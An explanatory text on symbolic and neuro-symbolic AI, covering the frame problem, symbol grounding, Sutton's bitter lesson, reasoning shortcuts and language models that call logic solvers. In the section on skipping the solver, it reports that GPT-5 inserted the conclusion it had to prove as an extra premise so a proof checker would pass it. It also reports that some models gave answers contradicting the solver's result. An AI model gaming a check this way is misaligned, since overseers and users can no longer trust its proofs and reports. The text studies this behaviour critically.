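A fact is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true before and the action did not make it false.

The robot now needs 400 such statements instead of nearly 20,000. In the shooting example, waiting does not unload a gun, so the gun stays loaded. However, Reiter's method requires the author to list everything that can make each fact true or false. For example, when the robot carries the Accounts tray to the basement, the letters in it move too. If the author forgets to include this, the program will look for the letters upstairs.

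### Symbols and what they stand for

The robot's program would run just as well if its author replaced "letter" with an arbitrary symbol throughout. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, makes the same kind of substitution in a few statements about cats. From "every g0537 is a g0083" and "g2536 is a g0537", a program can conclude that g2536 is a g0083 by checking only whether symbols are the same. People know that g0537 means "cat", but nothing in the program connects the symbol to cats. Brooks compares this to learning Korean from a dictionary written entirely in Korean, where every definition leads only to more Korean words.

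In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He asked how the meaning of symbols could belong to the system itself, instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in Worgan and Damper, 2007, *Symbolism and enactivism*). He proposed a hybrid system. A neural network would learn to recognise basic categories such as "horse" and "stripes" from sensory input, and a symbolic system would combine them, so that it could define a zebra as a striped horse without having seen one.

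Others disagree with Harnad about where meaning must come from. Aaron Sloman argues that some concepts must be innate, because having experiences already requires concepts. Brooks built robots that react directly to their sensors, without a symbolic model of the world. Worgan and Damper compared the three views in a small simulated world, where an agent had to keep a set proportion of cells alive on a grid. A well-designed reactive agent did as well as one that planned ahead. Planning helped when the task was too complex for people to design good reactions, and hurt when the agent had learned a wrong model. But the agent's sensors gave it the proportion of live cells directly, so it never had to solve a recognition problem such as identifying a cat.

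In many applications, people do the grounding. For example, someone using a search engine chooses the words, reads the results and decides which page is relevant. A robot that works alone has to do its own grounding.

### Counting the possibilities

A program with complete and well-grounded knowledge may still not have time to use it. If there are b choices at each step, there are b^d possible sequences of d steps. This growth is called combinatorial explosion. In noughts and crosses, the number of choices shrinks with each move, so players can fill the board in 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders. Luger shows that symmetry reduces this number. There are only three different opening moves, which are a corner, the middle of a side and the centre. Applying symmetry to the first two moves leaves 12 × 7! = 60,480 orders.

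Chess has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking ahead ten moves, five for each player, gives 35^10, or about 2.8 million billion sequences. A computer that examined a billion a second would need 32 days. Looking two moves further would take it more than a century. Chess programs therefore need more knowledge to tell which moves are worth examining, and either people must write that knowledge or the program must learn it.

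Logical deduction has the same problem. Lenat and Marcus estimate that Cyc could draw tens of billions of new conclusions in a single step. Its language can express almost anything that English can, including what one country hopes another believes, and no known method reasons quickly in a language that expressive. Cyc had a general theorem prover as a last resort, but the team noticed that the prover had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. They turned it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran faster.

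Cyc relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners. One of them stores chains of locations in advance, so Cyc can look up in one step whether Austin is in the Milky Way. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team showed its reasoning to experts, asked how they avoided the slow parts, and often wrote another reasoner. The team was now writing by hand both Cyc's knowledge and the methods for reasoning with it quickly.

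### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton's 2019 essay offers a general explanation for projects that stall in this way. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Computing power keeps getting much cheaper, over periods only slightly longer than a typical research project.
2. Search and learning can turn extra computing power into better results. Hand-written knowledge improves only when people write more of it.
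3. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the added complexity makes it harder to benefit from more computing power.
4. In the long run, therefore, methods based on search and learning win.

Sutton's evidence is a series of cases in which general methods outperformed hand-written knowledge. In 1997, deep search beat chess programs built around human understanding of the game, and search combined with learning later did the same in Go. Statistical methods overtook speech recognisers that relied on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. He also argues that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so researchers should build in only the methods that let a system discover them.

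Sutton objects to building in what people have already discovered about a subject, or think they have, but not to hand-written search procedures or learning algorithms.

In 2025 he applied the same argument to language models. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they use huge amounts of computing power but also depend on human knowledge from text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. He and David Silver made a similar case in the essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". One of their examples is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's mathematics program, which generated a hundred million proofs by practising with a formal proof system that people wrote by hand.

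### Replies to Sutton

Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within days, in a post called "A Better Lesson", arguing that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. Image-recognition networks work well partly because their designers built in the assumption that a cat looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton accepts that design in his essay, so the two disagree mainly about how much to build in.

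Another reply is that people can write some kinds of knowledge down exactly. The speech researchers were guessing how people recognise words, and more data could show that they had guessed wrong. But the rules of chess define how a bishop moves, and the legislature sets the tax rate, so neither is a guess. A network that estimates the rate from old tax returns can at best match the figure in the law, and will be out of date when the law changes. Mathematical rules are exact in a similar way. Physics is less clear-cut, because engineers often write simplified equations that fail under unusual conditions.

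Google DeepMind's AlphaZero used the rules of chess and Go to look ahead. Its successor, MuZero, learned to predict the consequences of moves for itself and played about as well, so a program may not need hand-written rules to choose good moves. But an ordinary program containing the rules still had to determine which moves MuZero could actually make and who had won.

This reply does little to defend Cyc, because most of its assertions try to describe what people take for granted, which no authority defines. Language models have since absorbed far more of this knowledge from text than Cycorp's staff wrote down, as Sutton's argument would predict. DEC, by contrast, set the facts that XCON's rules described, since it decided which parts it sold and supported. Those rules could be exactly right, but DEC still had to change half of them every year.

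Sutton's argument is also about the long run. He accepts that built-in knowledge helps at first, and for DEC that help lasted long enough to configure 80,000 orders.

### What symbolic methods can still do alone

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* tests how far a program can get without a neural network. It presents AlexNot, a 2026 program that solves puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can write the rules in advance, and a few examples are too little data for ordinary neural network training.

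AlexNot evolves a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid, scoring candidates on accuracy and simplicity. Hand-written pattern detectors, based on ideas such as movement and counting, guide the search. People can read the winning program to see which rule it uses.

It scored 13.33% on the benchmark's public evaluation set, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035. The top three of the 1,455 teams in the 2025 ARC Prize contest scored 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64% (ARC Prize, 2025). Those teams faced hidden puzzles, whereas anyone can study the public ones, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

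Much larger systems do far better. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, more than six times AlexNot's score, but it cost $13.62 per puzzle, nearly 400,000 times as much. The usual human score of 100% is misleading. It means that at least two of the two to ten people who tried each puzzle solved it, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that about 53% is a fairer comparison with the AI scores.

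Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest. The combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, 7.5 percentage points above NVARC's winning score. Part of the difference may be because the leaderboard and the final ranking use different hidden puzzles.

Case and Danger do not want AI to return to purely symbolic methods. AlexNot's results are also compatible with Sutton's argument, because people supply only the building blocks and hints, and search finds the rule for each puzzle. Cycorp's staff, by contrast, tried to write the answers themselves.

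## Building rules into a network's training

A network can use the rules of addition, which are easy to write down, to learn what handwritten digits look like, which nobody can describe exactly. In a standard test, each training example is a pair of images of handwritten digits labeled only with their sum, so the network has to work out the individual digits from the sums.

Rules are hard to build into training because training needs gradients. A gradient measures how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly, which determines the direction to shift the weight. But a rule such as "the digits add up to 3" is either true or false of the network's answer. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves the answer the same, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction. The usual solution is to apply the rule to the network's probabilities instead of its final answer.

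### Learning digits from their sums

Suppose the first image shows a 1, the second shows a 2, and the label is 3. To keep the example small, suppose also that 1 and 2 are the only digits. The network gives these probabilities:

| | "1" | "2" |
|---|---|---|
| Image one | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Image two | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The digits add up to 3 if they are 1 and 2 or 2 and 1, so

P(sum = 3) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

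The loss, the number that training minimizes, is −ln 0.62, or about 0.48. It would be zero if the right sum had a probability of 1.

This loss changes smoothly with the network's outputs. Raising the probability of "1" for image one from 0.8 to 0.85 raises P(sum = 3) to 0.64. Raising the probability of "2" for image two from 0.7 to 0.75 instead raises P(sum = 3) to 0.65. Training therefore moves both classifications in the right direction, although the only label was the sum. The second image gets the stronger push because the network is more confident about the first, and if image one is a 1, a sum of 3 requires image two to be a 2.

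### Weighted model counting and the semantic loss

The same calculation works for any rules K that a program can check:

P(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every c that satisfies K together with y

Here x is the input, y is the label, and c assigns a value to each concept, such as the two digits. In logic, a model of a formula is an assignment that makes it true, so this sum is called weighted model counting. It is the special case of De Smet and De Raedt's general formula in which the logical value is either 0 or 1.

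Robin Manhaeve and colleagues built DeepProbLog on this idea in 2018. A programmer writes the rules in a version of the logic programming language Prolog, and the network supplies the probabilities of some of the facts. In the same year, Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced the semantic loss, which turns the sum into a penalty for an ordinary network:

semantic loss = −ln(total probability of the outputs that satisfy the rules)

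The training procedure multiplies this penalty by a chosen weight and adds it to the usual loss. Suppose the office from earlier requires every letter to go into exactly one of two trays, and the network gives a letter probabilities of 0.9 for Accounts and 0.6 for Complaints. Accounts alone has probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and Complaints alone has probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The probability of exactly one tray is therefore 0.42, and the penalty is −ln 0.42, or about 0.87. Training reduces the penalty mainly by lowering the 0.6 for Complaints. The penalty doesn't depend on the correct tray, so the office can also train on letters that no clerk has sorted.

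### Degrees of truth

Logic Tensor Networks, which date from the same period, use fuzzy logic instead, and combine the statements' degrees of truth by arithmetic. In the default version:

- A and B = a × b
- A or B = a + b − a × b
- not A = 1 − a

The loss is 1 minus the average truth of the rules over the training examples. The statement "the first image is a 1 and the second is a 2, or the first is a 2 and the second is a 1" has a truth of 0.56 + 0.06 − 0.56 × 0.06 = 0.586, while its probability is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. The truth is lower because the formula subtracts 0.56 × 0.06 for the case in which both halves are true. That case is impossible, since the first image cannot be both a 1 and a 2.

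Fuzzy logic can also give different values to formulas that mean the same thing. In a version that multiplies truth values for "and", if A has a truth of 0.8, "A and A" has 0.64, so how a programmer words a rule can affect what the network learns. Another version defines "A or B" as a + b, up to a maximum of 1. Two half-true statements then make a completely true one, and training can stop without settling whether either statement is true. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that probabilistic logic has neither problem. Fuzzy logic is faster because it doesn't have to add up all the possible combinations, but training with it is more likely to get stuck at a poor solution.

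Probabilistic systems usually treat the concepts as independent given the input, which introduces a distortion of its own. Suppose a network has determined that one image is a 1 and the other a 2, but not which is which. It should give "1, 2" and "2, 1" a probability of 0.5 each. If it instead classifies the images independently, with a probability of 0.5 for each digit, all four pairs get 0.25, including "1, 1" and "2, 2", so P(sum = 3) is only 0.5. It can give a sum of 3 a probability of 1 only by favoring one order completely, even though both orders have the same sum.

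### What exact counting costs

Two digits have 100 possible combinations, and ten digits have ten billion. Weighted model counting is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that involve counting solutions, and no known method is fast for every formula. It is at least as hard as SAT solving, because a program that can count a formula's solutions can also determine whether it has any.

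Many useful rules have a structure that makes counting much easier. To add the digits shown in ten images, a program can take one image at a time and keep only the probability of each running total. This takes 4,140 multiplications, whereas checking every combination of digits would mean going through ten billion cases. DeepProbLog searches for such savings automatically by compiling the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications that calculates each shared partial result once. Gradients pass back through the circuit to the network. But for some rules, even the best circuit is too large to use.

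Other systems approximate. Scallop can keep only the most probable ways of reaching an answer. If it kept one in the digit example, it would use 0.56 and ignore the other 0.06. DomiKnowS can draw a sample of combinations instead of going through them all. Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, timed all three on four small tasks:

| Training time per example, in milliseconds | DeepProbLog | Scallop | DomiKnowS |
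|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two handwritten digits | 5.8 | 6.5 | 37.7 |
| Learning arithmetic concepts from lists of numbers | 5.5 | 0.9 | 77.5 |
| Checking who is a real person and where they work | 20.7 | 1.5 | 14.9 |
| Is there a red shape above a blue circle? | 755.1 | 13.2 | 81.0 |

DeepProbLog was slightly faster than Scallop at adding digits but took 57 times as long on pictures of shapes, although each picture contained only a few objects. Some of the differences come from the software rather than the method, such as the time DomiKnowS spends loading all its data into memory. The tasks are far too small to show how any of the three systems would perform with thousands of rules.

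### Right sums from wrong digits

If every training pair consists of a 1 and a 2, every sum is 3, and a network that reads every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1 will get all the sums right. Training does not favor the correct network over this one. If all the probabilities in the first example are swapped, P(sum = 3) is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7, which is still 0.62. The mistake shows up only on other pairs, such as two 1s, for which the network answers 4.

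Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. The network gives the right labels and satisfies the rules, but its symbols stand for the wrong things. A reasoning shortcut is a form of the symbol grounding problem. Adding pairs of 1s labeled with the sum 2 to the training data would remove this particular shortcut.

In other cases no amount of data helps. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The rule treats the two alike, so a car whose network labels pedestrians as red lights will always stop when it should, and training won't correct the error even if the data contain every combination of lights and pedestrians. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on during an emergency even when there is a pedestrian in the road.

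The mistake also spoils two advantages of explicit rules. The car's explanation for stopping would be a red light that isn't there. And engineers could prove that the car stops for everything the network labels as a pedestrian, but the proof wouldn't cover the pedestrians that the network labels as red lights.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, measured how much better a model can predict labels than the concepts behind them. In one test, which involved adding two digits, each training pair had either two even digits or two odd ones. They scored models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false identifications. DeepProbLog scored 0.94 on the sums but 0.06 on the digits, and its digit predictions used only about half of the ten digits.

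They also trained systems on simulated traffic scenes and then switched to the ambulance's rules. DeepProbLog's score for choosing the right action fell from 0.80 to 0.62, and that of Logic Tensor Networks fell from 0.82 to 0.72. An ordinary network without built-in rules fell further, from 0.93 to 0.47. In this test, a network that used CLIP, a large image model trained beforehand, coped with the change better than the systems with built-in rules, falling only from 0.90 to 0.81.

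### Counting the shortcuts

It is possible to work out how many shortcuts a task allows before training anything. A shortcut of the simplest kind is a fixed misreading α, which replaces each true combination of concepts g with another combination α(g). If β(g) is the label that the rules give to g, then:

number of shortcuts = number of readings α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data, minus 1

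The 1 is for the correct reading.

The rule XOR labels a pair of bits 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. A network could read each of the four possible pairs as any of the four, which makes 4⁴ = 256 ways to read the whole set. To get the labels right, it must read 00 and 11 each as either 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 each as either 01 or 10. That leaves 2⁴ = 16 ways, of which 15 are shortcuts that produce the right labels from misread bits. The number of shortcuts grows quickly when many combinations share a label. Ten combinations with the same label can be misread among themselves in almost ten billion ways.

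The network's design can rule out most of these shortcuts. If the same classifier reads each bit separately, the only shortcut left for XOR is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. For addition, reading each digit separately this way leaves no shortcuts, provided the training data include every pair of digits.

In 2023, Kaifu Wang and colleagues found a general condition under which a low enough error on the labels guarantees a low error on the concepts, for tasks in which one classifier reads k images separately. When all k images show the same value, the rule must give a different label for each value. Addition meets this condition, since 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 are all different, but XOR does not, since it gives 0 for both 00 and 11. The guarantee weakens as k grows, because the limit on the concept error shrinks only with the kth root of the label error. With two images, cutting the error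 on sums from 1% to 0.01% lowers the limit on the digit error about tenfold.

For larger tasks, Bortolotti and colleagues wrote countrss, a tool that uses a model-counting program to do the counting. With three bits and complete training data, it found 24 readings that fit XOR and 6 that fit AND. With a single training example, the number for XOR rose to 192. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines the simpler question of whether a set of constraints allows any shortcut, and how much computing it takes to find out.

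### Tested remedies

The most direct remedy is for people to label the concepts as well as the answers. This takes a lot of work, and in the worst case they would have to label every combination. Another remedy is to train the network on a second task that uses the same concepts. If each pair of digits also has a label for whether the first is larger, a network that swaps 1 and 2 will get that label wrong. But a second task may still allow other shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a training set with two pairs, 4 and 5 with the sum 9, and 3 and 2 with the sum 5. A network can read 4 and 5 as 3 and 6, and 3 and 2 as 4 and 1, and still get both the sums and the comparisons right.

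Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tested a method that needs very few labels. The network turns each image into a point in an abstract space. A concept's prototype is the point for its labelled image, or the average point if there are several. The closer a new image's point is to a prototype, the higher the probability the method assigns to that concept. A network that swapped 1 and 2 would have to place most 1s near the labelled 2, even though they look like the labelled 1.

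They compared this with other remedies on the task with pairs of even or odd digits. One remedy makes the network redraw the image from the digits it has read, which penalises it for reading different digits as the same one. Another, entropy regularisation, rewards it for using all the digits. These are the F1 scores for recognising the digits:

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
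|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Redrawing the image | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy regularisation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| All three of these together | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Training first on one labelled image per digit and altered copies | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Prototypes from one labelled image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

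Training first on the labelled images, even with more than 150 altered copies, helped much less than prototypes did, so the labels alone don't explain the result.

The method depends on having examples of every concept. In a task about coloured shapes, DeepProbLog scored 0.94 with prototypes for all the concepts, 0.65 when one had no labelled example and 0.42 when two had none. On real driving scenes, 126 images labelled for 21 concepts raised DeepProbLog's score only from 0.08 to 0.16, and the scores varied so much between runs that the gain may be due to chance. Prototypes work only if images of the same concept end up close together, which is easier to achieve for a handwritten digit than for a pedestrian who takes up a small part of a busy street.

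Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, changed the logical part of the system by encoding rules and constraints together in one matrix. They found that how the rules are connected to the network critically affects whether it takes shortcuts.

Engineers who can't remove a shortcut may still be able to detect it. A method called bears trains several networks, usually five to ten, to get the labels right while encouraging differences in how they identify the concepts. If some networks swap 1 and 2 and others don't, their average prediction is uncertain about both digits. The networks agree on any concept that the rules and data determine, so people can label only the concepts on which the networks disagree.

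### Encouraging a rule and enforcing it

The semantic loss affects only training, so engineers can discard the rules afterwards and the network runs no slower. But the network can still break the rules. Suppose it gives a new letter 0.9 for Accounts and 0.6 for Complaints. If the office's program accepts every tray that scores above 0.5, the letter goes into both. Even a network that never broke the rule in training may break it on a letter unlike those it trained on.

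An output layer can enforce the rule instead. It removes the forbidden combinations (here, both trays or neither) and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. Accounts alone gets 0.36 ÷ 0.42 = 0.86 and Complaints alone gets 0.14, so the letter goes into Accounts. No letter can end up in two trays, whatever the network's weights.

DeepProbLog also enforces its rules when it runs, because it gives any label that contradicts them a probability of zero. Logic Tensor Networks use the rules at run time but can still give an answer that is inconsistent with them. CCN+, which Giunchiglia and colleagues published in 2024, adds a final layer that makes a network's outputs comply with a set of logical requirements, and it uses the requirements in training too. DomiKnowS can pass the network's scores to an optimisation program that finds the best combination the constraints allow. To enforce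 rules at run time, a system has to keep them, and often a large circuit, for as long as it runs.

Samadi and Schuppert (2026), in *From Hybrid Mechanistic—Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI*, suggest a way to decide which rules to enforce. In a model of a bioreactor, a tank in which cells grow, mass is conserved however much data the engineers have. If a network has to learn this law, how strictly the model obeys it will depend on the size of the training set. They therefore keep such laws as fixed equations and let the network learn what the laws leave open, such as how fast the cells grow. A rule of thumb with exceptions can go into the learned part. They also measure how much probability a network gives to combinations that break the rules. For the letter above, this probability is 0.58.

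Enforcing a rule does not prevent reasoning shortcuts. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's test with even and odd digits, CCN+ scored 0.01 for recognising the digits, although its output layer guaranteed that its predictions obeyed the rules. With prototypes and one labelled image per digit, it scored 0.95.

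## Calling a symbolic solver from a language model

A language model can write out the rules of each new problem in a formal language and send them to a solver, whereas engineers who build rules into a network's training have to know them beforehand. The model decides to use the solver, translates the question, receives the solver's answer and reports it. The solver guarantees only that its answer follows from the formulas it received.

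### A park ticket, step by step

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe an Amazon service that checks chatbots' answers against a company's written policies. One of their examples is a park with these rules:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but anyone who gets a discount pays a $10 processing fee.
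- Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits worth $1 each. Credits cost $0.60 each and come in blocks of five. Anyone who uses them gets at most 25% off.
- The visitor pays 10% tax on the final expense.

A visitor over 65 has $35.40 and asks whether that is enough in the low season. The model decides that this is a job for a solver and translates the question. If c is the number of credits that the visitor buys and uses, the formulas are roughly:

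- base = 0.75 × 50
- discount = 0.40 if c = 0, and 0.25 if c > 0
- fee = base × (1 − discount) + 10
- c is a multiple of 5, and c ≤ fee ÷ 2
- total = 1.1 × (fee − c + 0.6 × c)
- total ≤ 35.40

An SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver to numbers, looks for a value of c that satisfies every line. Without credits, the fee is $32.50 and the total is $35.75, which is more than the visitor's $35.40. With 15 credits, the fee rises to $38.13 because the discount is smaller. The visitor pays $9 for the credits and the remaining $23.13 in cash, for a total of $35.34 with tax. The solver returns c = 15, and the model reports that the visitor can get in by using credits. When An and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, to judge the answer "No, $35.40 is not enough", both wrongly accepted it.

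Suppose the model omits the rule about credits and writes c = 0. The solver then proves that the visitor cannot get in. The proof is valid, but it applies to a park that does not take credits, and nothing in the solver's output shows the mistake.

### How translations go wrong

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) lists the ways a translation can depart from the text. A model may drop a premise, invent one or reverse an if-then statement. Writing "and" in place of "if" turns "all suppliers send invoices" into "everything is a supplier and sends invoices". Contradictory premises do the most damage, because in ordinary logic they let the solver prove any statement.

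Some sentences have more than one correct translation. "Every student read a book" can mean that all the students read the same book or that each read a book, not necessarily the same one. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites audits in which up to 48% of sentences had several legitimate readings.

Ordinary writing also leaves assumptions unstated. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 400 examples from non-disclosure agreements according to strict logic. In 89 of them, the contract had originally been labelled as supporting or contradicting a claim, but strictly it did neither. For example, one contract lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. It does not follow that the recipient must keep to the purposes stated in the contract, because the contract may not state any.

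Wang and colleagues then had five language models translate contracts into logic. Using the formulas from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the SMT solver Z3 classified 74.5% of the claims correctly. The model itself classified 83.0% correctly from the same formulas. The other four models also did better than the solver. With the formulas from three of them, Z3 scored about 48% or lower, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 48%. Z3 uses only what the formulas state, so it cannot make up for a missing assumption, whereas a model can guess what the formulas were meant to express.

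Even a low error rate matters when a problem has many statements. If a model translates each statement correctly 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the probability that it gets all twenty statements of a problem right is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

If a language model translates each statement correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will translate all twenty statements in a problem correctly about 67% of the time. Raising that to 98% would require 99.9% accuracy per statement. In practice errors are not independent, since a model that misreads a term once may misread it throughout. This concentrates the errors in fewer problems, so more than 67% of problems may be error-free. But real policies can be far longer. Amazon's service turned one 274-page document into 1,467 rules. At 98% accuracy, about 29 of those rules would be wrong on average, whether or not the errors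 were independent.

### Catching translation errors

One remedy is to translate the same text several times and compare the results. Amazon's service uses three language models to translate each chatbot answer, and a solver checks whether the translations agree in meaning. By default, the service approves an answer only if all three agree and the answer follows from the policy. An and colleagues tested it on 563 answers, three times each, using policy rules that no person had reviewed:

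| Method | Valid answers approved, out of 1,131 | Other answers approved, out of 558 |
|---|---|---|
| Solver with one translation | 317 | 27 |
| Solver with three translations that must agree | 169 | 10 |
| Unanimous vote of three language-model judges, no solver | 366 | 30 |

Requiring agreement removed nearly two-thirds of the wrong approvals, but also almost half of the right ones. An and colleagues report a "soundness" above 99%, meaning that fewer than 1% of all decisions were wrong approvals. A service that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. The service approved 179 answers, fewer than half as many as the language-model judges did. Of these, 5.6% were wrong, a modest improvement on the judges' 7.6%.

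Solvers also return error messages, which help a model fix a missing bracket or an undefined variable. The messages are less useful when a formula is well formed but means the wrong thing. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) tested repeated correction with feedback from a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. On a set of mathematical statements, the share of correct translations rose from 52% to 60%. On a set of everyday sentences, the third round of corrections fixed nothing and made some correct translations wrong, which lowered the share from 64% to 63%.

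Clark and Katz's program gives a model feedback on whether its formula captures the meaning of a sentence. It analyses the sentence with a hand-written grammar of English, derives the readings the grammar allows, and uses a solver to check whether the formula is equivalent to any of them. This feedback raised the share of faulty formulas that models repaired from 4.8% to 22.8%. Showing the model the closest reading raised it to 62.6%, although this comes close to giving the model the answer. If the grammar cannot handle a sentence, the program gives no verdict.

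People can also review the formal rules, which they need to do only once for each version of a policy. An and colleagues tried this with an airline's refund policy. One passage denies a refund to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, and a later passage makes exceptions, such as for passengers the airline refused to let board. The automatic translation missed the connection and produced two rules that contradict each other for such a passenger. Before the review, the service approved 11 of the 44 valid test statements and 2 of the 18 invalid ones. After several hours of human work, it approved 20 of the valid statements and none of the invalid ones. The reviewers had used about two-thirds of the test statements while correcting the rules, so the improvement on new statements may be smaller.

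In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) try to prevent errors by training models to translate better. A wrong formula can still give the right answer to a yes-or-no question by luck, so they reward the formula as well as the answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses slightly more than 1 point. The model earns another point if its formula is equivalent to the correct one. A solver tests this by searching for a case where one formula is true and the other false. This test works on the training puzzles, which a program generated from known formulas, but not on a new question from a customer, for which nobody has a correct formula.

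### Skipping the solver or changing the problem

A good translation into formulas does not help if the model does not rely on the solver. Wang and colleagues prompted five models to classify contract claims by running the solver on the formulas. All five sometimes skipped the formal reasoning and output a conclusion that contradicted the solver's result.

A model can also change the problem after translating it. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate 303 logic problems and prove their conclusions. When the models wrote the translation and the proof together, they usually reported failure if they could not find a proof. In another version, they had to finish the translation before starting the proof. GPT-5 then added premises in 107 of 909 attempts, and in more than half of these the new premise was the conclusion it had to prove. The proof checker accepted such proofs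 because every statement follows from itself.

An ordinary program can catch changes to the premises by comparing them before and after. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed the premises at the proof stage, but it mistranslated some of them at the start, and this comparison cannot catch those errors.

### Routing questions to solvers

Engineers can have a router, instead of the language model, decide when to use a solver. A router is a component that sends each question to a suitable program or model. *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen, 2026) describes a router built for a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The router sends arithmetic, algebra and logic questions to three hand-written solvers, and word problems to Phi-4-mini, a small language model.

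The router first replaces the words and numbers in a question with labels of 12 kinds. For example, "calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number. Each kind of question has its own finite automaton, which is a set of states with a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the next label. If the arithmetic automaton ends in an accepting state after reading the labels in order, the router treats the question as arithmetic. If no automaton accepts the question, the router sends it to the language model.

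The L* algorithm learned the automata. It proposes sequences of labels, and Phi-4-mini or a simple set of rules checks whether each sequence belongs to a category. L* then builds an automaton and tests it on 40 labelled questions. If the automaton gets one wrong, L* uses the mistake to refine it. Although nobody wrote the finished automaton by hand, people can inspect it state by state.

Sadhu and colleagues tested the system on 100 new questions, 25 of each kind. They limited the length of Phi-4-mini's answers in tokens, the pieces of words that a language model writes one at a time. These are the percentages of correct answers:

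| System | Arithmetic | Algebra | Logic | Word problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned router, up to 512 tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 98.3 |
| Learned router, up to 30 tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12 | 78.0 |
| Program-of-Thought | 96 | 88 | 16 | 88 | 72.0 |
| Model that chooses among the same solvers | 95 | 76 | 59 | 5 | 58.7 |

Program-of-Thought, the best of the agents compared, has the model write a Python program for each question. It trails the router by 26 percentage points, 21 of which come from logic questions. It had to translate those questions into Python, whereas the router had an engine built for questions in exactly that style. The model that chose its own solver often failed to call the logic engine or wrote faulty calls.

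The test is too small and too tidy to show how the router would perform in ordinary use. Running each question three times added little information, because the solvers always give the same answer. Each kind of question came from a single dataset with its own wording style, so perfect routing shows mainly that the automata can distinguish these styles. An earlier version with hand-written routing rules also routed every question correctly and scored 99.0% overall. Any advantage of the learned router would have to come from new kinds of question, which the test did not include.

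A router can also choose between solvers. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) cites a comparison of three symbolic tools in which the quality of a model's translations varied greatly between tools and strongly affected its accuracy. The best solver for a question may therefore be the one whose language the model writes best. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) choose solvers separately for each problem.

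### Following the rules without a solver

A model that could reliably apply written rules itself would not need to translate them for a solver. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested this by giving 11 models short programs together with the formal rules of the programming language. In one version they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that + meant subtract and 5 + 3 was 2. In another they replaced the symbols with characters from a rare ancient script. The models had to work out the values of the variables at the end of the program. These are some of their scores, in per cent, on programs that people had written:

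| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |

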